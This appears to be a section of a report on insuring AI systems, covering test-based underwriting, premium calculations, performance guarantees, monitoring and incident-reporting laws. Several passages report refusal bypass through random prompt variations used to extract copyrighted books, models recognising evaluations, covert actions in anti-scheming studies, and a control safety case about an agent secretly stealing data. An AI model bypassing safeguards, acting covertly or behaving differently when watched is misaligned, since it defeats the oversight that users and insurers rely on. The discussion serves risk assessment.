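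Insurers face the most pressure to relax security requirements in a soft market, when they have plenty of capital and compete to sell cover. In a hard market, which usually follows heavy losses, cover is scarce, and insurers can raise prices and insist on better security. Requirements therefore tend to tighten after losses that stricter requirements might have prevented.

Reinsurers could offset some of this pressure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that cyber insurers pass on half their premiums to reinsurers, so a reinsurer that refused to reinsure policies that don't require basic controls could change the terms many insurers offer. Supervisors could set similar minimum requirements. But reinsurers also compete with each other, and competition law restricts what rival insurers may agree. The report therefore suggests that reinsurers, industry bodies and regulators should lead the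 coordination.

Compulsory insurance would help in a different way, because a customer that became safer could not then drop its cover. Trout's demand that the insurer have a strong credit rating would also make it harder for insurers to win business by charging too little.

A single specialized insurer would keep more of the benefit of its safety work, since no competitor could take its customers. Trout cites research in which monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses, and he credits the small number of kidnap insurers with keeping ransoms from encouraging more kidnappings. But he also warns that an insurer covering every frontier developer could reduce its claims by keeping the industry's usual practice undemanding. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a firm by that practice, so a better safeguard at one developer could make all the others look careless. Strict liability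 would remove the insurer's incentive to keep standards low, because it would have to pay for the harm regardless.

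## Testing as evidence for underwriting

An insurer can charge safer firms less only if it can tell which firms they are. Car insurers rely heavily on past claims for this, but an AI system has often changed by the time its claims arrive. Suppose an agent gives a customer bad advice in June, the customer sues in December and the case settles 18 months later. The insurer then knows what that failure cost, but the vendor may have replaced the agent's foundation model several times since. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that valuable claims data can take a year or more to influence underwriting, and predicts that insurers will soon lose the advantage their private records give them.

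Test results go out of date too, but a tester can repeat a test on the new version within days. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four AI models in August and September 2025. By the end of November, one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was no longer available in Anthropic's Claude app. An insurer could have run the same test on its successor without waiting for a new record of lawsuits to build up.

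### Four kinds of test

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends four kinds of test.

| Test | Procedure | What an insurer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Every model answers the same standard questions | Roughly how models compare |
| Performance evaluation | One system does realistic tasks under normal conditions | How often it fails |
| Red teaming | Experts try to make the system fail | How bad a failure can be |
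| Chaos testing | Testers introduce faults, such as false data from one agent | Whether a failure spreads |

Benchmarks are too general for pricing one customer's policy. Two agents built on the same foundation model can fail at very different rates if, for example, only one looks up the company's terms before answering. Red teams need to test a system over long conversations, because a model that refuses a harmful request at first may comply by the tenth message.

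The report combines the results in a schematic formula:

> premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a failure, probability is the chance that a given task fails, and exposure is the number of tasks. Three other factors adjust the price for the system's design and safeguards, the industry that uses it, and the risk that many policies incur losses at once. Performance evaluations provide a rough estimate of the probability until claims records improve.

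### From a failure rate to a premium

Suppose an online retailer wants to insure an AI agent that answers 500,000 questions about refunds a year. The retailer and the insurer first have to define a failure. They count only answers that promise a refund the retailer's terms do not allow, because counting every wrong answer would include harmless mistakes. Testers then draw 3,000 questions at random from last year's records, since real questions contain the spelling mistakes and muddled requests that invented ones tend to lack. The agent answers them all, and reviewers find 12 failures, a rate of 0.4%.

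At that rate, the agent would promise about 2,000 improper refunds a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the insurer estimate the cost of each one from what the same mistake costs when human staff make it. If the average is $60, the expected loss is $120,000 a year.

The 12 failures could be a lucky result. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 0.65%, and a cautious insurer would price at that rate. It would also add an accumulation charge. Suppose there is a 2% annual chance that a bad update to the foundation model multiplies the failure rate by ten for a month, which would cost an extra $90,000 on this policy. The expected annual cost is $1,800. But if the insurer has 400 similar policies that depend on the same model, it could lose $36 million at once. Holding $36 million in capital at 10% a year would cost another $9,000 per policy.

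| Item | Calculation | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.4% × 500,000 × $60 | $120,000 |
| Uncertainty charge | 0.25% × 500,000 × $60 | $75,000 |
| Accumulation charge | $1,800 + $9,000 | $10,800 |
| Premium, if expenses and profit take 20% | $205,800 / 0.8 | $257,250 |

More testing would reduce the uncertainty charge. If the testers ran 12,000 tests and again found a failure rate of 0.4%, the upper limit would fall to about 0.51% and the charge to $33,000. The extra 9,000 tests would lower the insurer's costs by $42,000 a year, so they would be worth running if each cost less than about $4.67.

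The formula in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has no separate term for uncertainty, so the insurer has to include it in the probability. In their model of automated diagnosis, Ge and Zhu add a separate allowance for behavior that nobody yet understands to the loss from ordinary errors, then multiply the sum by the number of users. They expect the allowance to shrink as people learn more about AI.

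The factor for system design can also lead an insurer to count the same safeguard twice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends discounts for good safeguards, noting that cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security and that nuclear insurers' premiums differ by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. But if the retailer's agent was tested with its safeguards on, those safeguards have already lowered the measured failure rate. A further discount would be justified only for a safeguard whose effect the test could not measure, such as a limit on the size of any refund.

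A single failure rate is also too crude when failures differ in cost. Ge and Zhu distinguish a healthy patient whom the system wrongly diagnoses with Covid-19, who loses some working time in quarantine, from an infected patient whom it misses. The developer can trade one error for the other by changing how sure the system must be before it reports an infection. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 patients are infected, a false alarm costs $500 and a missed infection $20,000:

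> strict setting: 950 false alarms + 500 misses = $10.5 million
>
> sensitive setting: 2,850 false alarms + 250 misses = $6.4 million

The sensitive setting makes more than twice as many errors but costs 39% less. An insurer that looked only at accuracy would charge more for the safer system. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) develops a general method for estimating liability from a model's predictive performance, and argues that organizations can manage their liability through such design choices.

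Agents are harder to score because one task may involve dozens of actions. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* prices them from traces, which are records of what an agent did at each step. Experts who checked 300 of the paper's risk labels accepted 295 unchanged. The paper also tests whether the method works for unfamiliar customers by setting prices using all but one customer profile and applying them to the one left out. It does not present the results as final insurance rates. The experts' agreement shows that the labels are reasonable, but the prices can only be checked against actual insurance claims.

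The retailer in the example might well refuse the $257,250 policy. Its expected loss is $120,000, and if the failure rate really is 0.4%, chance alone would move the yearly total by only a few thousand dollars. The retailer can budget for that. It has more reason to insure against the agent performing much worse than the test suggested.

### Munich Re's performance guarantee

Munich Re's aiSure insures this kind of shortfall by reimbursing vendors when their models miss a guaranteed level of performance. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by the company's underwriting lead for AI risks in North America, describes it as covering errors above expectation. In one example from Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, a vendor guarantees that its fraud detector will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions.

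The promise varies with the product. Carrier Management (2022) describes a guarantee for TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of electric-car batteries without a manual test. Munich Re also describes a regional bank that wants to use its own AI models to value houses before it grants mortgages. The insurer covers losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. That condition is harder to check than a percentage, because someone has to decide how a human would have valued the same house.

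Before setting a price, Munich Re examines how the developer collected data, trained the model and plans to update it. Its analysts then study past performance, including results from stress tests, changes over time and differences between groups of cases. Averages can hide large differences. Suppose a fraud detector catches 99.9% of card fraud but only 90% of fraudulent bank transfers. If transfers are 6% of the fraud cases in the test, it catches 99.3% overall and appears safely above a 99% threshold. If transfers are half of a customer's fraud cases, it would catch only about 95% of that customer's fraud.

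The threshold also has to allow for chance. According to Emerj, Munich Re estimates the probability distribution of the performance measure and uses it to set the guarantee. If the detector's true detection rate is 99.3%, it will miss an average of seven frauds a year for a customer with 1,000 frauds a year. In about one year in ten, it will by chance miss more than ten and breach the 99% guarantee. For a customer with 10,000 frauds a year, the chance of a breach in any year is below one in 1,000. The same guarantee is therefore much cheaper to insure, per dollar of fraud, for the larger customer.

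Munich Re's researchers have worked on making such estimates cautious. Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, use a technique called conformal prediction, which judges a new prediction by the errors in earlier ones. Suppose the bank's model has valued 999 houses that later sold, and 20 valuations were wrong by more than 10%. A simple version of the method treats the next house as one more possible failure:

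> estimated failure probability = (20 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 2.1%

The observed rate is 2.0%. On average, this estimate is no lower than the true probability, whatever kind of model the bank uses. This mathematical guarantee requires the next house to come from the same market as the earlier ones, so it no longer holds if house prices suddenly fall.

Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium, and that payment does not require anyone to be legally liable. In Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger*, Berger says that a policy can pay for each error or only when the error rate crosses a threshold, regardless of the cause. The losses he had seen came from chance or from changes in the data, never from a mistake by the developer's data scientists.

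Prosiegel distinguishes two kinds of change in data. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because criminals switch from cards to bank transfers. In concept drift, the same inputs come to mean something different, for example because criminals learn to imitate ordinary purchases. Monitoring the inputs can reveal covariate shift quickly, but concept drift may show up only when customers report fraud that the model missed.

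A guarantee based on a rate can also leave the largest losses uncovered. A detector that catches 99.2% of 10,000 frauds meets the guaranteed 99%, but if the 80 it misses cost $50,000 each, the customer loses $4 million and receives nothing. The parties could avoid this by weighting each fraud by its value.

Generative AI is also harder to test because a question may have many acceptable answers. Munich Re therefore ties each evaluation to one specified task, asks the developer to limit the permitted questions, and requires a test sample that represents all of them. It pays if damage occurs and the model misses the agreed standard. If a vendor's product relies on another company's foundation model and that model gets worse, Munich Re may pause the guarantee, change the threshold or adjust the fee. These terms protect the insurer from a risk the vendor cannot control, but a pause would leave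 the vendor without cover when failures had become more likely.

Munich Re describes the product as suited to frequent errors that each cost little. Larger limits are becoming available. The Royal Gazette reports that the insurer Mosaic has partnered with aiSure to offer up to €15 million in cover for missed accuracy targets. This cover still pays for a measurable shortfall, and a test can estimate the probability of that shortfall because the failures are common enough to count.

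### Telling safer systems from riskier ones

Tests can also reduce adverse selection, because an insurer that can tell two systems apart does not have to charge the same premium for both. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* illustrates this with an experiment in which Ahmed and colleagues tried to make four models reproduce copyrighted books. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If it refused, they tried random variations of the request, such as swapped letters and odd capitalization, until one worked. They then kept asking for more text and counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word.

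For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

| Model | Variations needed | Share of the book reproduced | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes these differences largely to safeguards, and so to how well each company manages its risk. Two of its contributors, A. Feder Cooper and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the experiment. But the experiment does not support a ranking, because the researchers used different settings for each model, and they explicitly declined to compare the models' overall risk. Most of their attempts with other copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text, so an insurer that tested only *Harry Potter* would badly overestimate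 the average share recovered.

Even in a fair comparison, which model looks riskier would depend on who uses the product. Claude reproduced the most text, but only after the researchers had bypassed its refusals, while Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request. An insurer covering a homework app would worry more about plain requests, but Claude's result would matter more if the insurer expected determined users to look for weaknesses. A useful underwriting test would give every model the same books, settings and number of attempts, and would report results both for plain requests and for attempts to bypass refusals.

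An insurer can separate safer AI agents from riskier ones with a fairly small test. Suppose some agents fail in 0.5% of tasks and others in 1.5%. In 1,000 tasks, the safer agents average five failures and the riskier ones 15. If the insurer treats any agent with ten or more failures as high-risk, it will misclassify about 3% of the safer agents and 7% of the riskier ones. With only 100 tasks, 22% of the riskier agents would have no failures.

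Small tests are also easy to manipulate. If a vendor with a riskier agent runs five tests of 100 tasks each, it has a 71% chance of at least one perfect result to show the insurer. The insurer therefore needs to see every result or arrange the test itself. Newsmax reports that Armilla tests models for weaknesses before agreeing to insure them. Armilla declines some uses, including medical diagnosis and mental health, so even an insurer that tests carefully may refuse some risks it can measure.

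### What 3,000 clean tests prove

A test without any failures leaves a surprisingly large risk. If an agent's failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence by setting this chance to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

An agent that fails about 0.1% of the time would still pass all 3,000 tests one time in 20, and it would fail about 1,000 times in a million tasks.

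| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, but the tests alone cannot show that. Whether a limit is low enough depends on how much each failure costs. An insurer can easily bear a thousand improper refunds at $60 each, which total $60,000, but a thousand deleted databases at $1 million each would cost $1 billion.

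Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. If each test lasted an hour, 1,000 copies of the agent would need 125 days to finish, and the vendor might have replaced the model by then. If one test failed, the testers would need about 4.7 million tests in total to support the same claim.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose the testers write 100 scenarios and reword each one 30 times. They have 3,000 tests, but if the agent treats every version of a scenario alike, they have learned no more than they would have from 100 tests. The highest plausible failure rate is then about 3%, not 0.1%.

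### Why catastrophes resist testing

Insurers care about some AI catastrophes that might happen only once in several decades. Testers can't realistically run enough trials to measure such a low rate directly, and three other problems would remain even if testing were free.

Attackers look for requests that work rather than choosing them at random. GPT-4.1's safeguards failed only at the 5,179th variation, so a red team that stopped after 3,000 would have reported that they held. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A successful red-team attack shows that a loss can be at least that severe, but when an attack fails, the insurer learns only that a particular team could not make it work in the time it had. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore overstates the evidence when it says that red teaming can put an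 upper limit on the severity of a loss.

Conditions also change after testing. A deployer may give an agent access to a payment system that the testers never included, or customers may start using the agent for new purposes. Suppose the agent never fails at the kinds of task tested, but 1% of its real tasks are of another kind, and it fails at 20% of those. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%, twice the limit that 3,000 tests without a failure seemed to establish. More of the same tests would never detect these failures, although usage data might.

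Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

A model's ability to recognize a test matters to an insurer only if the model then behaves differently, and there is some evidence that models do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often included remarks that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found that this awareness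 reduced covert actions. An insurer that lowered its price in proportion to the measured improvement would give a 97% discount, part of which might reflect the model's awareness of being tested rather than a lower risk in ordinary use.

Test recognition is probably a small problem for the refund agent. Testers can replay real customers' questions, and suspecting a test is unlikely to improve the agent's knowledge of the refund terms. It is a much larger problem when testing for catastrophes, because testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid. They have to use a simulation, which may contain clues that it is a test.

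### Capability tests and safety cases

A capability test measures whether a system can do something dangerous when skilled testers help it as much as they can. If a model cannot find serious flaws in software even with that help, an insurer has good reason to think that criminals will not get much help from it, and does not need to estimate how often they would try. This reasoning is only as strong as the testers' efforts. The tests also need a secure environment, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face during a capability test showed.

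This reasoning stopped working for cyberattacks with Anthropic's Mythos models, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws when their safeguards were off. An insurer could no longer assume the models were incapable of a major attack, so it had to judge whether the safeguards would hold. The US government was apparently not convinced they would. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that, as of July 2026, wider releases had been banned or delayed, partly on national security grounds.

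A safety case can help with that judgment. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI developer. A red team measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer then estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would deter.

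Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to use a model for an attack that causes $1 billion of damage, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding with the model's help. Without safeguards, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If evading the safeguards takes 50 hours of work, and 99% of the attackers would give up before then, the expected loss falls to $10 million. Red teaming measures only the 50 hours. The other numbers come from experts' judgment, and an error in any of them changes the expected loss in proportion. If one attacker publishes a method that works, everyone else may need only minutes.

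Another kind of safety case is designed to hold even if an AI agent can recognize a test. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, considers an agent that might secretly steal data from the company running it. A red team builds a version of the agent that tries to steal the data, and the company measures whether its monitoring and restrictions stop that version. The result does not depend on whether the original agent would have recognized a test, but the red team's version must be at least as good at stealing data as the real agent could be.

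Like the misuse example, this describes a hypothetical deployment, so an insurer has no losses to check it against. The insurer can still use the argument to write the policy. If the company's case depends on monitoring every action and repeating the red teaming after each model change, the insurer can make both a condition of cover.

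## Monitoring, incident records and investigation after a loss

Monitoring means observing an AI system while people are using it. It records how the system responded to its users, which testing can only predict. Insurers can use that record to limit how long a failure lasts, to update the price of a policy and, after a loss, to prove what happened.

Methods for monitoring AI systems in use are still immature. After three workshops and a literature review, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems* takes the findings to mean that no validated methods or agreed metrics exist yet. An insurer that makes monitoring a condition of cover therefore has to specify what the deployer must monitor and how quickly it must respond.

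### The cost of finding a failure late

Suppose a delivery company's agent starts overcharging customers after a software update. It harms 200 customers an hour at $50 each, so the loss grows by $10,000 an hour:

> found after 72 hours: 200 × $50 × 72 = $720,000
>
> found after 1 hour: 200 × $50 × 1 = $10,000

Monitoring reduces the loss from the fault by a factor of 72, although it doesn't make the fault less likely. If the company has a 10% chance of such a fault each year, faster detection cuts its expected annual loss from $72,000 to $1,000. If monitoring cost $30,000 a year, the company would still save $41,000 a year on average. But if monitoring also raised ten false alarms a year, and each stopped the agent for long enough to lose $4,000 of sales, they would cancel $40,000 of that saving.

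The company also has to stop the agent once it knows about the fault. If it needs five more hours to find someone who can restore the previous version, the loss rises from $10,000 to $60,000. Cyber insurers already give customers a hotline to lawyers and investigators. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that AI insurers also arrange in advance for engineers who can isolate a faulty agent or return it to a safe version.

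When one customer finds a fault, an insurer can get its other customers to stop their agents, which a single deployer cannot do. If a faulty update costs each of 100 customers $10,000 an hour and each takes 72 hours to notice, they lose $72 million in total. If one notices within an hour and the insurer gets the others to stop their agents an hour later, the total is about $2 million.

### Agents that fail plausibly

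*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes silent failures, in which an agent leaves its task incomplete without any error message or unusual delay. These are harder to detect than crashes because the output can look normal and standard monitoring software has no error or delay to flag.

AI agents often fail to notice when a software tool returns a plausible but wrong value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) gave six models multi-step tasks and introduced faults into the tools they were using. The agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but did so for plausible wrong values, such as numbers off by 20% to 60%, in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without an introduced fault, so some of their correct detections were probably luck. If false alarms were equally likely in every trial,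 the agents noticed only about 44% of the wrong values.

Kraishan also told two of the models to check every result, but this didn't improve detection. The six models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, which were well behind the best models by late 2026, so newer agents may do better.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu operates. In one, an error page got into the system's stored data. The model turned it into an invented analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent this to the user as a routine summary. Wu calls such behavior "fail-plausible".

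The 22 failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The delivery company would lose $14.4 million in 60 days. Wu's system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automated checks, but a person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures. A follow-up paper, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), reports that half an hour of reading each week still found more than the automated checks did for another two months. This evidence comes from one system, and its operator classified the incidents. Wu also counted only failures that the automated checks had missed at first, so the 70% does not show that people detect more failures overall than automated checks do.

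*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Reviewing a random sample is more realistic. If the delivery agent serves 2,000 customers an hour and overcharges 200 of them, a person who checks 20 cases an hour has an 88% chance of seeing at least one overcharge in the first hour. If it overcharges only two an hour, the reviewer needs about 35 hours to have a 50% chance of seeing one. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every overcharge in the sample.

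Ordinary security software is unlikely to fill the gap, because it looks for intruders rather than bad decisions by an authorized agent. Hinton reports that Erin Kenneally coded 357 public AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that standard cyber controls would have partially helped in 28 of them and would not have helped in the other 329. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the result, so it would be useful for someone independent to repeat the coding.

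An insurer can also test the monitoring itself, which would be far more informative than a questionnaire answer that monitoring is in place. After discovering that 67 checks had been running on empty text for months, Wu deliberately broke parts of the system to see whether the alarms worked. An insurer could ask a deployer to introduce a harmless fault without warning its staff, then measure how long they take to respond.

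### Premiums that follow use

An annual premium can become outdated within months if a customer starts using its agent much more. The refund agent in the testing example fails in 0.4% of answers and each failure costs $60, so its expected loss is 24 cents per question. Suppose the retailer buys insurance during a pilot, when the agent answers 2,000 questions a month, and launches it fully three months later, when the number rises to about 42,000 a month. A premium based on the pilot would allow for $5,760 of claims in the year, but the expected claims would be about $91,000.

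Under a usage-based premium, the retailer would pay per question or per thousand questions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares this to commercial car insurance that tracks driving. It predicts that light users would benefit most because they would no longer subsidize heavy ones. AIUC's partners report anecdotally that use typically jumps when a company moves from a pilot to full operation.

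Model providers commonly measure use in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model that reasons at length before answering may use many times more tokens per question without creating more risk. Counting completed tasks would avoid this problem. For an agent whose main risk comes from payments or deletions, counting those actions would be better still.

Cloud companies and model providers already hold much of the data insurers need. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that they could tell insurers which model version a customer uses, whether its content filters are on, and how often its agents make payments or change outside systems. They could also classify outputs by subject without revealing the text. If a customer service agent began giving financial advice, the insurer would see that the risk had changed and could raise the price or ask for new safeguards.

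The report argues from cyber insurance that this kind of attention reduces losses, because the best quarter of cyber insurers had much lower loss ratios than the market average. But it ranked the insurers by those same loss ratios, so the best quarter would beat the average even if it had only been lucky. A survey of German businesses provides better evidence. Cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy, though insurers may have accepted firms that were already safer.

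Sharing usage data raises privacy and commercial objections. An agent's logs may contain medical questions or payment details that the deployer has no right to give an insurer. Even simple counts of use could reveal how fast a business is growing. A model provider also has reason to be careful, because its data might show that its model caused a loss. An insurer that pays a claim can often try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Deployers that run open models on their own computers have no model provider to supply the data.

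*Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats anonymity as a solvable engineering problem. That is plausible for pricing, which needs only totals, but an investigator needs to see the actual conversation. A sensible compromise would be for the deployer to send the insurer totals every month and keep the full logs, sharing them only if it makes a claim.

### Logs and the cause of a loss

Insurers often try to limit accumulation risk by excluding losses that start with the provider of a foundation model. To apply such an exclusion, the insurer has to show that the foundation model caused the loss, rather than software or data the deployer added.

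Suppose the retailer's agent tells a customer that returns are free for 90 days when the limit is 30. The wrong answer looks the same whatever caused it. The log might show any of the following:

| Evidence in the log | Likely cause | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up terms that said 90 days | The retailer's outdated document | No |
| The agent looked up the correct terms but answered 90 | The foundation model, if it makes the same mistake without the retailer's software | Probably |
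| The retailer had instructed the agent to avoid refusing refunds | The retailer's instructions | No |
| The customer's message contained hidden instructions | An attack | It depends on the wording |

To tell these cases apart, the deployer has to record the customer's message, its own instructions to the agent, the documents the agent retrieved, every tool call, and the exact model version. It also has to keep these records long enough to cover claims that may arrive months after the failure.

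An investigator can then run the same input on the foundation model alone. One run proves little because a model can respond differently to the same input. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs of the same task without an introduced fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. If the model gives the wrong answer in 50 of 200 runs, it is probably at fault. If it never does, the retailer's additions are a more likely cause. However, the provider may have withdrawn the model by then, or an outside web page that misled the agent may have changed.

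In the US, an insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies. Without logs, it may have to pay for a loss it meant to exclude. In the earlier example of a bad model update that cost 400 retailers $90,000 each, the cause would determine whether the insurer owed $36 million or nothing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore calls such an exclusion effectively unenforceable unless insurers require the necessary records. The paper predicts that few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation, but the deployer has to record the data before anyone knows which ones will be.

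A good investigation also examines the deployer's decisions. The agent may have invented the 90-day limit because of a weakness in the model, but the retailer may have ignored the same mistake in a test. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured report on the causes before they settle a major claim. Some deployers will resist because they fear lawsuits, as companies have after cyberattacks.

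Investigators might eventually examine a model's internal processing to find out why it gave a particular answer. According to the report, this is unlikely to be practical soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are and providers would have to reveal trade secrets.

### Incidents per unit of use

Deaths per mile driven show whether roads are becoming safer even as traffic grows. AIUC attempts a similar measure for AI with its incident and usage indices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that AIUC set each public data series to 1 in its first year, normally 2023, and then averaged the series.

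| Index | Data series | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Reports in the AI Incident Database; OpenAI's disclosures; Anthropic's disclosures; lawsuits | 3.77 |
| Usage | Gemini users; ChatGPT users; ChatGPT messages; tokens processed; business spending on model access, counted twice | 19.26 |

These values correspond to growth of about 100% a year in incidents and 350% in usage, and their ratio gives the fall of about 80% in incidents per unit of use:

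> 3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196

AIUC repeated the calculation without each series in turn, and then without each possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions.

The report nevertheless calls the index fragile. The index has only three yearly values, and some series have no data for 2023. The incident index combines harm that occurred with harm that companies prevented, for example by banning an account, and with claims that nobody has proved in court. A company that looks harder for misuse will report more of it. Most of the usage data comes from consumers, although the report is mainly about businesses that use agents.

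Leaving out one series at a time cannot correct a bias that affects several of them. If the public learned of 10% of incidents in 2023 but only 2% in 2025, the measured rate would fall by 80% without any improvement in safety. AIUC suspects that underreporting in the incident database is growing. A comparison using only OpenAI's data gives a much smaller decline. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports increased 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by about 12%.

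The index gives some reason to think that routine failures are becoming rarer per use, although total incidents still almost quadrupled. An insurer could not set a premium with it because it doesn't measure the cost of an incident.

### Shared incident records

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on volunteers and press reports, contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that reports can lag days or months behind the events. It also divides the number of incidents by a measure of exposure where one exists, such as the miles self-driving cars have driven in California. Most AI agents used in business have no equally good measure.

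Public databases rarely include the cost of an incident. Deployers and insurers know the costs, but each sees only its own cases. If a type of failure affects one policyholder in 1,000 each year, an insurer with 500 policies has a 61% chance of seeing no cases in a year. Ten such insurers that pooled their records would expect to see five.

Competitors can share safety information, as they do in aviation. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential system for pilots and others to report mistakes and near misses. Airlines also pool safety data through a separate program. Malpractice insurers have similarly shared data on anesthesia claims.

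Cyber insurers were slower to share their records. They kept them to themselves for years, and several large insurers formed a company to pool them, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. US antitrust law already allowed insurers to pool claims data, so *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes the delay to competition. It argues that AI insurers have less to lose by sharing, partly because figures such as hallucination rates cannot help attackers. This is true of the rates, but a detailed report of how someone bypassed a model's safeguards could help attackers a great deal.

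Voluntary reporting systems will probably miss the incidents that most embarrass developers. The report therefore recommends that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents, as US states have done for data breaches, starting with a California law.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

Several governments now have such laws for AI, but they apply mainly to the developers of the most powerful models.

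| Place | Deadline for a report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

All three laws cover models trained with very large computing power, which California and New York define as more than 10²⁶ operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) includes among the incidents that California developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from loss of control over a model, and a model's use of deception to escape its developer's safety controls. National Law Review's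 *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of Illinois's other requirements start only in 2028.

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself make a business subject to the developer requirements.

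The European Union has required developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents since August 2, 2025, according to Agent Liability EU's *Future Proof The Authority Stack* (2026). A separate reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring. The European Commission expected this duty to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since amended the AI Act and postponed its main high-risk rules, so it is unclear how many companies must already comply. DLA Piper (2025) adds that much of the Act's definition of a serious incident is vague, including what counts as serious harm to property.

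These laws will give insurers little help with ordinary claims. The delivery company would not have to report its $720,000 loss under any of the three state laws, because it only uses an agent. The reports also go to public authorities, which may not share them with insurers. And a reporting deadline that starts when a failure is discovered does not help anyone find a silent failure sooner.

### Harm that is fast or irreversible

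Monitoring saves the most money when a loss grows over time and someone can stop it, and much less when an agent does all the damage at once. If an agent sends $2 million to a criminal's account in one transfer, an alarm a minute later helps only if a bank can still recover the money. If an agent publishes a hospital's patient records, the hospital can take them down, but people may already have read or copied them. An automatic shut-off reacts faster than a person, but one that waits for evidence of harm will also be too late to stop the first transfer.

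To prevent such a loss, a monitor must recognize the danger before the agent acts. Many models write out their reasoning first, and a person or another model can check it for signs of trouble. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that this reasoning does not always show why an agent acted. In 2026, developers also found some models' written reasoning less dependable for monitoring. An insurer should therefore be reluctant to give a large discount for a safeguard that relies on reading this reasoning, especially if the agent can make payments or delete data without approval.

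## Constraint design: limiting what a system can do

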